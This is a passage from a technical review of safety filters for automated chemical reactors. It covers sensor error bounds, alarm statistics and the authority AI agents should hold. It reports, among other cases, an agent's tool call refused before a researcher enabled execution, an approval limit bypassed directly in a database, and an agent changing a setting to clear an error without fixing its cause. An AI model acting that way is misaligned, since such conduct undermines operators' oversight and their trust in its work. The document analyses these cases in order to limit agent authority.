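The guarantee assumes bounded sensor noise, an estimator with a known error bound and an exact model of the system. The exact model is the hardest to provide for a reactor. The band also widens as the prediction looks further ahead, especially when the reaction is accelerating. Just after the stirrer restarts with 0.3 mol of accumulated reagent, a small temperature error grows by about 3% per second. If that rate held for the 30 s the jacket needs to become cold, a 3 K error would grow to about 7 K. If the filter has to allow for a coolant failure,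 its fallback can't include cooling, which leaves only the headroom rule.

### Margins based on probability

Belief-based filters replace the fixed error bound with a probability distribution over possible states, usually a normal distribution from a Kalman filter. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (Walia, Black and colleagues, 2025) requires the average outcome in the worst 0.1% of cases to be safe. For a normal distribution, this means a margin of 3.4 standard deviations. If the 16 K headroom in the example reactor had a standard deviation of 3 K, the margin would be 10.1 K and the filter would allow 0.059 mol. Averaging over the worst 1% instead would allow 0.08 mol.

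Their simulations also tested an estimator that assumed the wrong noise distribution. The sensor read about 10% high on average, with noise that grew with the measured value, but the standard estimator assumed fixed noise and no bias. When a vehicle had to follow a winding path, about 14% of runs with the standard estimator failed and never recovered, while no run failed with the correct noise model. The standard estimator's tracking error was ten times as large as that of the estimator with the correct model, but it reported less than half as much uncertainty. The simulation delivered a measurement only every 10 s, to exaggerate the effect.

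In *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation*, Lin and Egerstedt (2026) set the margin in proportion to the standard deviation of the predicted safety value at the next step, so the filter becomes more cautious as its predictions become less certain. They assume normally distributed noise, which is unbounded, so a large enough disturbance will eventually break any safety limit. They therefore guarantee a bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps. In their motion-planning experiments, the method produced many more collision-free paths to the goal in a given time than two other probability-based methods.

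A safety guarantee for a fixed period suits a reactor because a dose has an end. A probability for each decision can be misleading. With one decision every 10 s, the 50-minute dose involves 300 decisions, and if each had an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe decision would be 26%. That chance would be lower if errors persisted from one decision to the next, as a bias does, but the filter's designer would still have to calculate it for the whole run.

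| Method | Main assumption | Guarantee | Lost freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement-robust (Dean and colleagues, Cosner and colleagues) | Known error bound | True state stays in the safe set | Full margin at all times; a valid function may not exist |
| Robust (Nanayakkara and colleagues) | Error bound needed only to state the guarantee | Original set for small errors, enlarged set for larger ones | Excess caution when errors are small |
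| Output-feedback backup (van Wijk and colleagues) | Known error bound, exact model, safe fallback | A safe command always exists | Margin grows with prediction time |
| Belief-based (Walia and colleagues) | Normal distribution with the correct noise model | Safe with a chosen probability | Margin grows with reported uncertainty |
| Stochastic (Lin and Egerstedt) | Normally distributed noise | Limited risk over a set number of steps | Margin grows with predicted uncertainty |
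| Learned (Rober and colleagues) | Errors like those in training | None | Less than its worst-case version |

### What a reactor test would have to show

The experiments in these papers used vehicles, robots, a spacecraft and simple mathematical systems, but no chemical reactor. A reactor is easier to control in some respects, because its headroom depends on only two quantities and the effect of each dose can be calculated from the concentration and heat of reaction, if those are known. But researchers usually have no sensor to check their estimate of unreacted reagent, whereas they can check a robot's position with a second instrument.

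A convincing test would first check the error bound by comparing the estimates with laboratory analyses of samples taken during many batches. The batches would have to include slow starts, fouled walls and inactive catalyst, because estimators tend to be accurate when nothing is wrong. If about 300 independent batches produced no error above the bound, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such batches exceed it.

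An electric heater could make the first tests of the complete filter safe. Software would simulate the reagent and set the heater to release the heat of the simulated reaction. The researchers would know the true accumulation and could stop a simulated runaway by switching off the heater. The pump, jacket, thermometers and delays would be real. The results should include any limit the filter failed to protect, how much the filter slowed each dose, and how often it stopped a safe one.

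### When the possible states form a list

Some uncertainties are between distinct conditions, such as whether a valve is open or closed. A filter can handle these by keeping a list of every state that is still possible. For each command, it computes what every listed state would become and allows the command only if all the results are safe. After the command, it removes any state that the new readings rule out. Shields for delayed observations use the same rule, with a list of the states that recent commands could have produced.

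Suppose the example reactor has received a first portion of 25 mmol, and an infrared probe no longer detects the reagent. Either the fast reaction has consumed it, or a film covers the probe and nothing has reacted. The table gives the highest temperature a cooling failure could cause in each case, ignoring the thermometer's error.

| Command | Reagent has reacted | Film hides the reagent | Decision |
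|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 50 °C | 52.5 °C | Allow |
| Add another 25 mmol | 52.5 °C | 55 °C | Allow |
| Run the rest of the dose unchecked | 51 °C | 100 °C | Block |

The filter can allow a second portion as a test, since the portion releases heat at about 8 W if the reaction has started and almost none if it hasn't. Without such evidence, the filter could allow at most eight portions, because eight would bring the film case to 70 °C.

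A filter can also assign each state a probability and allow a command if the total probability of the unsafe states is below a threshold. If a film initially has a 3% probability and the threshold is 0.1%, the filter blocks the full dose. A heat-flow reading of 8 W, with a standard deviation of 2 W, is about 3,000 times as likely if the reagent is reacting as it is if there is a film. The reading lowers the probability of a film to about 0.001%, and the filter allows the dose to continue.

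Using probabilities keeps a very unlikely state from blocking the work indefinitely, but the result depends on the initial 3%, which someone has to estimate. Both versions also require the list to be complete, because heat from an unlisted decomposition would wrongly rule out the film.

If a safe command can lead to a situation with no safe continuation, the software has to look more than one command ahead and check which combinations of possible states still allow one. Ten possible states form 1,023 combinations, and thirty form more than a billion, so a practical filter needs a short list of possible states.

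### When the error bound is wrong

Any guarantee that uses an error bound depends on that bound being correct for the sensors and the model. Suppose the thermometer has slipped partly out of the liquid and reads 10 K low, but the filter allows for an error of only 3 K. The filter calculates a worst case of 65 °C and permits another 0.05 mol. After that dose, a cooling failure could take the contents to 77 °C. The filter's calculations would still satisfy the barrier condition at every step, because they start from the faulty reading.

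An unknown reaction can make the filter fail even when the estimate is within its bound. Suppose the vessel contains the worst-case 0.12 mol of unreacted reagent, but overheating causes it to decompose and release 300 kJ/mol instead of 100. The reagent could then release 36 kJ, and the contents could reach 89 °C. A more accurate sensor would not help, because the barrier function uses the wrong amount of heat per mole.

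Past data can support a bound on estimation error but not prove it. If technicians measure the error in 19 batches and use the largest as the bound, the next batch has a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding it, even if the equipment and chemistry stay the same. A sensor fault changes the conditions, so the earlier batches provide little information about the error it causes.

The bound can vary. Dean and colleagues let it depend on the measurement, and van Wijk and colleagues let it change with time. A laboratory filter could widen the bound when a reading becomes stale or a calibration expires. If the stirrer stops, the filter could assume that any reagent added afterward remains unreacted. But a fault that gives no detectable sign leaves the bound at its normal width.

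### When no command is permitted

Widening the error bounds when they are in doubt leaves the filter with fewer permitted commands, and eventually none. In the opening example, no more reagent can be added once the error bound on the unreacted heat reaches 13 kJ. Waiting may not help, because an undetected offset of 0.5 K between the reactor and jacket thermometers adds 9 kJ of possible error per hour, which would widen the bound from 8 to 13 kJ in 33 minutes. By then the reagent may have reacted completely, but the filter's estimate of the unreacted heat would be less certain than before.

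Cooling the contents creates headroom but slows the reaction, so the reagent stays unreacted for longer. Sometimes the possible states also require opposite responses. A warmer jacket, for example, could mean that the thermometer reads low or that the reaction has slowed. Stopping the pump is safe in both cases, but no single temperature change is right for both. Stopping a flow can also be harmful, because at Iwakuni the gas that someone unintentionally stopped was stirring the reactor. Before the first dose, a designer therefore has to find a fallback that is safe in every listed state and confirm that the equipment can carry it out.

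A filter that blocks too much also gives staff a reason to switch it off, as the Berlinguette Lab did with its safety sensors. Reducing the largest measurement error does the most to raise the amount the filter can permit. With a perfect thermometer, the filter in the opening example could permit 0.08 mol instead of 0.05. A spectrometer that measured the unreacted reagent to within 6 mmol would cut the error in the unreacted heat from 8 kJ to 0.6 kJ, and the filter could permit 0.124 mol.

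## When should a filter trust, cross-check or distrust a reading?

A reading can be reliable enough to justify one command but not another. If the example reactor's thermometer is overdue for calibration, its reading of 50 °C is still a good reason to leave the cooling on, but not to let someone open the vessel. How much evidence a filter requires should depend on how much harm the command would do if the reading were wrong, and on whether a later command could undo that harm.

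### Evidence for each command

Vyas and Mercangöz tested a rule set of this kind, called ADMIT, on AI agents in their simulated chemical plant. To change a setpoint, an agent has to cite relevant process data and confirm that the control loop is in automatic mode with a verified measurement. To open the valve that releases gas from the reactor, it needs pressure data and a recovery plan. It may not bypass a protective interlock, whatever evidence it cites.

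*ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI advice to industrial plants, also assesses a proposed action separately from the diagnosis behind it. A correct diagnosis can still lead to a harmful command. An agent could correctly conclude that the reaction in the example reactor has slowed, then propose heating the contents, which would make the accumulated reagent react faster.

Rules for the example reactor could look like this:

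| Command | Harm if the reading is wrong | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| Read an instrument | Usually none | None |
| Continue cooling | Overcooling, which leaves reagent unreacted | Coolant flow; no feed while the reactor temperature is in doubt |
| Add reagent | Stored heat that no later command can remove | Trusted temperature, good mixing, and an upper bound on unreacted reagent that leaves room for the dose |
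| Raise the temperature | Faster reaction, possible decomposition | Two independent temperature readings, and evidence that little reagent remains |
| Open the vessel | Injury | Safe temperature, pressure and composition from separate instruments, and a person's confirmation |

Reading an instrument is harmless unless it draws a sample or disturbs the process. Raising the temperature needs more evidence than adding a small dose because heating affects everything already in the vessel. Quickly heating the slow version of the reactor to 60 °C at the end of dosing would raise the highest temperature that a cooling failure could cause from 71.6 °C to almost 82 °C.

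Opening the vessel needs the most evidence because it immediately exposes a person. A pressure gauge may show atmospheric pressure because its line is blocked, so before allowing the vessel to be opened, the filter could admit a little nitrogen and check that the gauge responds.

A command can pass ADMIT's basic checks and still be a mistake, because they test the evidence, the agent's authority and the operating procedure but don't predict what the command will do to the plant. Vyas and Mercangöz therefore also tested a version that simulates the next 30 minutes before accepting a command.

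### Four tests of a reading

A filter can trust a reading, within its stated error, if it passes four tests:

- **Fresh.** The process can't have changed by more than the margin allows since the measurement. For the example reactor's thermometer, that can mean an age of less than 4 s.
- **Calibrated.** The last calibration is still valid and covers the present range and conditions.
- **Plausible.** The value and its rate of change are physically possible, and the reading responds to commands such as a change in jacket temperature.
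- **Consistent.** The reading agrees, within the combined errors, with a source that doesn't share its wiring, calibration or software.

The filter should cross-check a fresh, plausible reading if the sensor's calibration has expired or the reading disagrees with another source. Until the cross-check is complete, the filter should widen the error bound and permit only commands that are safe whichever source is right. If the reactor thermometer shows 50 °C and a second thermometer in the same liquid shows 54 °C, the filter should calculate the permitted dose at each temperature and use the smaller one.

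A filter should distrust a reading that is stale, physically impossible, or known to come from the wrong place, such as a probe above the liquid. The filter then has to work without it. To estimate unreacted reagent, for example, it can use the pump log and assume that nothing has reacted since the last reliable estimate.

As with spectra, the filter should require less evidence to act on a reading that indicates danger than on one that indicates safety. For example, it should pause the pump on a doubtful reading of 75 °C but not restart it on a doubtful reading of 50 °C. The filter can therefore ignore a distrusted sensor when deciding whether to permit a command but still let it trigger a pause.

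### How often is an alarm real?

Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 has a real temperature excursion, 1 run in 50 has a false spike, and every excursion triggers the alarm. In 1,000 runs, the laboratory can expect about 1 real alarm and 20 false ones:

probability that an alarm is real = 1 / (1 + 20) ≈ 5%

Stopping can still be the right decision when only 1 alarm in 21 is real. A stop costs the same whether the alarm is real or false, so if stopping prevents the loss from an unhandled excursion, it is worthwhile whenever that loss is more than 21 times the cost of a stop. For example, if a stop ruins a batch worth $200, the filter should stop for any excursion that would cost more than about $4,200.

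A second sensor can help separate real excursions from spikes. Suppose it confirms every real excursion and 5% of the spikes. Of the 21 alarms, it would confirm the real one and, on average, one of the 20 false ones, so a confirmed alarm has a 50% chance of being real. Stopping is then worthwhile if an excursion is more than twice as bad as a stop.

No sensor confirms every real excursion. The next table assumes that the second sensor misses 10% of them.

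| Evidence | Real, per 1,000 runs | False, per 1,000 runs | Probability real | Stop if an excursion costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm only | 1 | 20 | 5% | 21 stops |
| Second sensor agrees | 0.9 | 1 | 47% | 2.1 stops |
| Second sensor disagrees | 0.1 | 19 | 0.5% | 191 stops |

If an excursion would be 500 times as bad as a stop, the filter should stop even when the second sensor disagrees with the first, so waiting for the second sensor only delays the stop. The cross-check affects the decision when an excursion would be between about 2 and 191 times as bad as a stop.

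The result depends heavily on the assumed rates. If half the false spikes come from a shared power supply and appear on both sensors, a second sensor that confirms every real excursion would also confirm 10 false alarms for each one, and a confirmed alarm would be real only 9% of the time. The result also depends on the state of the process. If excursions occurred in 1 of every 20 runs in which the stirrer had stopped, an alarm in such a run would be real 72% of the time, even with the same rate of false spikes. A filter that used one fixed probability of an excursion would therefore underestimate the danger when the stirrer had stopped and reagent had accumulated.

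Pausing the pump for two minutes barely disrupts the experiment, so a 5% chance of a real excursion justifies it. Quenching the reaction (adding something to end it) ruins the batch, so it may need stronger evidence. The filter can pause the pump at the first alarm and check the second sensor during the pause. It may have only seconds to do this if the stirrer has just restarted with accumulated reagent in the vessel.

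### Why blocking every command can be dangerous

If a filter blocked every command when a reading failed, a robot arm would usually stay where it stopped, but a reaction would continue. If the laboratory's software controls the temperature by sending regular commands to the cooling unit, blocking those commands also stops the temperature control. If the cooling unit then switched itself off at the end of dosing, the slow reactor would pass 70 °C in a little under half an hour.

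The filter should block commands that add reagent, add heat or open the vessel, and let cooling, stirring and venting continue. It should not restart a stirrer that has stopped, because mixing separated layers can start a runaway, as it did at Griesheim.

Cooling can often continue without the reactor thermometer. Suppose that thermometer fails in the slow reactor at the end of dosing, when the jacket is at 47.1 °C. The cooling unit can still hold the jacket at that temperature using its own sensor. The reaction releases 14.4 W at first and less as the reagent runs out, so the contents drift from 50 °C down towards 47 °C. Full cooling would be the right response to a real excursion, but here the reaction would be about 30 times slower at 0 °C, and most of the reagent would still be there when someone warmed the vessel again.

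Even stopping the feed isn't always the safest first step. The reaction in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant absorbs heat, and fresh feed helps keep the reactor cool. When the pressure reaches 4.00 bar, the protective system stops the heating and opens the gas outlets but leaves the feed running. If the pressure reaches 4.35 bar, it also cuts the feed to 40% and stops the plant. These settings are for one plant, but they show why a designer has to choose the safe response for each process in advance.

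### Three designs from 2026

Zhang and colleagues' auditable framework, published in October, has the most direct rule for bad inputs. Its gate divides the distance to each limit by a fixed scale and takes the smallest result. With a scale of 20 K, the example reactor would score 1 at 50 °C and 0.1 at 68 °C. If the score falls below a set threshold, or if a safety input is stale or invalid, the gate blocks pending commands and starts a preconfigured safe response. It then attempts recovery if the equipment supports it, and otherwise ends the run safely. The monitor works independently of the AI model and stays active during waiting periods.

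When telemetry is stale or the AI model's confidence is low, the design also lets the system restrict itself to reading instruments, prompt a person to confirm the next step, or move to a safer mode. Device descriptions mark irreversible operations, which would include adding reagent, so the software can require higher approval for them or forbid automatic retries.

The safety formula covers measured temperature, contact force and the robot's distance from glassware. It has no term for accumulation, so the slow reactor would score 1 at 50 °C no matter how much unreacted reagent it held. Zhang and colleagues state that chemical hazards outside the formula need separate controls and human approval.

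*Experiment-as-Code Labs* describes software that checks, before a step begins, that the required sensors are within their calibration periods and set up for the intended measurement. It would allow a command to heat to 80 °C only if the heater was free, 80 °C was within its safe range, and the request was consistent with its calibration. During the step, the software compares live readings with an expected range and can pause, abort or recover if they drift outside it.

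The paper separates explicit failures, in which a device reports an error, from implicit ones, in which it keeps working with an expired calibration or the wrong settings. It also notes that only some devices enforce safety themselves. Many centrifuges will not spin with the lid open, whatever command they receive, while some other instruments only raise an alarm and leave the response to the laboratory's software. A filter must distinguish between the two kinds, because an alarm from the second gives no protection unless the software responds to it.

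*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the third design, which focuses on automatic recovery for a robotic flow-chemistry platform. When an experiment stops unexpectedly, bridging software on the robot's computer classifies the fault and restarts the platform, unless the same fault would recur, as it would with a configuration error or an impossible recipe. If the same fault occurs twice in a row, the software stops and waits for a person. If it can't determine whether an experiment is still running, it records "unknown" and leaves the experiment alone, on the principle that destroying a running experiment is worse than diagnosing a fault late.

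That principle suits the platform's scale. Each experiment uses 0.65 mL of liquid with 0.065 mmol of starting material, which would release about 6.5 J at the example reaction's 100 kJ/mol. The example reactor's full dose could release 50 kJ, so a late diagnosis there could have much worse consequences than a lost batch.

Restarting after a crash is also riskier in a batch reactor, because the reagent from an unfinished run would still be in the vessel. The bridging software marks unfinished runs as failed, and someone has to submit them again, which would add another dose to that reagent. Zhang and colleagues' ban on automatic retries for irreversible operations addresses this problem.

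| Design | Response to a bad input or fault | Built or used | Proposed or not yet tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Block commands and start a safe response | Control engine, device connections, basic logging | Safety gate; safety statistics on hardware |
| *Experiment-as-Code Labs* | Refuse the step; pause, abort or recover during it | Conductivity measurements at six concentrations | Response to an expired calibration or faulty sensor |
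| Möller and colleagues | Restart; call a person if the fault repeats | Software tests and a five-day chemistry campaign | Response to a plausible but wrong reading |

Möller and colleagues have the most operating experience of the three, but their restart rule responds to faults that stop an experiment, and a thermometer that reads 5 K low doesn't stop one. Zhang and colleagues' gate and *Experiment-as-Code Labs*' calibration check come closer to addressing this kind of error, but neither project reports a trial with a faulty sensor.

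In a second experiment by Möller and colleagues, an agent searched for a liquid mixture with a particular contact angle, the angle at which a droplet meets a surface. Its program recorded every failed measurement as 180°, the worst possible result. Two of those failures occurred because a backlight had shifted slightly, and both were for mixtures close to the best found so far, so the false values biased the search away from that region. The agent later identified the problem and changed the program to retry a failed measurement up to twice and then leave the result blank. A safety filter needs the same rule, because a default of 0 W for a missing heat-flow estimate would look like a stalled reaction, and a default of 50 °C for a missing temperature would look like a normal one.

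### Restoring trust after a fault

A reading that returns to normal doesn't prove that the fault is gone, because a loose wire can reconnect for a minute. The interlocks in Vyas and Mercangöz's plant therefore stay active until someone requests a reset while the process is well inside the limit. The high-temperature interlock, for example, trips at 348 K and can reset only below 345 K. This gap prevents repeated switching near the limit but doesn't test the sensor. The simulation didn't require a sensor test, because its interlocks used the true process state.

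For the example reactor's thermometer, a filter could require these steps:

1. A technician finds the cause or replaces the sensor.
2. The thermometer passes the same jacket-temperature test as before dosing.
3. The reading agrees with an independent thermometer for ten minutes, or three of the reactor's 200 s time constants.
4. The state estimator accounts for the gap in its data. If the pump was off throughout, the last upper bound on unreacted reagent still holds, because the reaction can only have lowered it.
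5. The pump adds a 25 mmol test portion, and the filter waits for the expected heat before allowing more.

The filter must also keep a record of earlier faults. Möller and colleagues store their count of repeated faults on disk, so restarting the software doesn't erase it. The count resets only when a person takes responsibility for the equipment or a run finishes successfully. This rule alone would miss a loose wire that fails in every third run, because each successful run clears the count. To catch such faults, a laboratory could add a limit on faults per month.

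### What an AI agent can add

Interpreting an odd reading often requires context that fixed rules lack, and AI agents have begun to do this well. The clearest example is in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, from November 2026. An agent chose the order in which a liquid chromatography-mass spectrometry instrument analysed 28 small reactions, interpreted the results and decided which samples to repeat. It flagged two samples as possible failed transfers and a third as poorly drawn, and organic chemists confirmed its interpretations. For the weakest reactions, it noticed that an impurity was adding to the product signal, so it reported the amounts as upper limits.

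The agent could not operate the instrument directly. A researcher approved the method, the permitted samples and the number of injections, and separately enabled execution. Software then checked every request. It refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls, including an injection the agent requested before the researcher had enabled execution. During the longest period without a message from the researcher, almost eight and a half hours, the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

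This is good evidence that interpretation can be useful while authority stays limited, but the stakes were low, since a misjudged sample wastes an injection. The checks covered access to the instrument, not chemical hazards, and the team did not test the emergency stop. The interface also had no way to amend the approved campaign, so when the researcher wanted more injections, the new limit went directly into the database without formal approval. Someone could bypass a safety filter in a similar way to change a temperature limit.

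The agent's speed also limits its role. In simulated campaigns of 8 to 24 injections, it spent 10 to 24 minutes reasoning, or roughly a minute per injection, while the example reactor passes its limit 36 s after the stirrer restarts. Even Setty and colleagues' camera monitor, which was built to intervene during a run, took about 13 s to bring the pipetting robot to an effective halt, because the robot stops only between steps. Vyas and Mercangöz paused their simulated plant while the agent was deciding, so their results don't show whether the agent would have been fast enough.

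Other designs leave time-critical tasks to conventional software. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), a program without a language model monitors the sensors and alarms, and language-model agents plan the recovery. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) advises against using an agent when the process needs a reaction within milliseconds, when few faults are possible, or when existing rules already cover the problem. The last condition applies to a temperature limit on a known reaction.

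### Should an agent be able to dismiss an alarm?

The case for letting an agent dismiss alarms is that most of them are false. At the rates used earlier, a laboratory running ten reactions a day would have a false alarm about every five days. An agent can also check evidence that a threshold does not use. In Möller and colleagues' flow-chemistry campaign, one experiment returned a yield of exactly zero, which could have meant a failed reaction or a failed measurement. When the operator asked, the agent retrieved the raw NMR spectrum, estimated its noise, found no product peak in the expected region and concluded that the yield really was zero.

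Suppose an agent correctly dismisses 95% of false alarms and wrongly dismisses 5% of real ones. If 1,000 runs produce 20 false alarms and one real one, the agent would prevent 19 unnecessary stops and miss an average of 0.05 excursions. Using it is worthwhile unless a missed excursion is more than 380 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. This is a strong argument for using the agent when the worst a reaction can do is spoil a batch.

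The argument depends on the 5% figure, which is hard to establish. To show with 95% confidence that an agent wrongly dismisses fewer than 5% of real excursions, a laboratory would need to see it judge 59 of them correctly, with no mistakes. At one excursion per 1,000 runs, that would take about 59,000 runs. Testing with planted faults would be quicker, but the result would apply to real excursions only if the planted faults resembled them.

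Vyas and Mercangöz compared three methods of diagnosing faults at the moment of detection. A fixed set of rules ranked a true fault first in 14 of 20 scenarios, and two language models did so in 15 and 18. Many of the errors involved faults with similar early symptoms, such as a restricted gas vent and a biased pressure sensor. All three methods had a true fault among their top three in every scenario. These diagnoses are accurate enough to decide what to check next, but not to cancel an alarm.

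A second AI model may not catch the first one's mistakes. In one series of tests, an agent could act every five minutes. The plant stopped in 9 scenarios with no validation and in 11 when the same language model reviewed each action. Each scenario ran only once, so the difference may be chance, but the review wasn't a reliable safeguard. ADMIT treats an agent's diagnosis as an untrusted hypothesis that can't serve as the required evidence. Under that rule, an agent could still explain the likely cause of an alarm and collect the data a person needs to dismiss the alarm.

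### Calibrations and sensor selection

Changing a calibration needs more caution than dismissing an alarm, because a new calibration affects every later reading. An agent could notice slow drift sooner than a technician who checks the instrument twice a year. But a 2 K change in the example thermometer's offset would alter the heat-flow estimate by 10 W. Over a whole dose, that adds up to 30 kJ, enough to hide 0.3 mol of unreacted reagent.

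Möller and colleagues' agent made a smaller mistake of this kind with a measurement setting. The NMR spectrometer rejected an acquisition time of 1.64 s, so the agent changed it to 1.6 s, a value on the list of accepted options. The operator then noticed that the request had used a default hydrogen measurement instead of the intended fluorine measurement. The agent corrected the measurement type but kept 1.6 s, and the operator had to tell it to restore the original time. The agent's first change would have removed the error message without correcting its cause. The operator intervened before any experiment ran with the wrong setting.

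An agent could safely propose a new calibration if the filter also kept the old one. The filter would calculate the permitted dose with both calibrations and use the smaller result until a technician had compared the thermometer with a reference.

A controller that loses its thermometer may need another within seconds, and an agent might notice that a probe has slipped out of the liquid sooner than a fixed rule would. But the replacement may measure a different place, like the thermometers beside the cooling coils at Iwakuni. Designers can avoid most of this risk by listing acceptable replacements before the run and letting ordinary software make the switch. The agent could request a switch for temperature control, but the safety filter would still use every working sensor, including the one the agent wanted to leave out.

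In all three cases, the agent could have wide authority to make the filter more cautious but none to make it less cautious. It could pause the feed, request a cross-check or widen an error bound at any time, but it would need a new measurement or a person's approval to relax a restriction. The agent's mistakes would then mostly cause delays. Its stop request should trigger the safe response prepared for the reaction, so that it can't switch off the cooling by asking for everything to stop.
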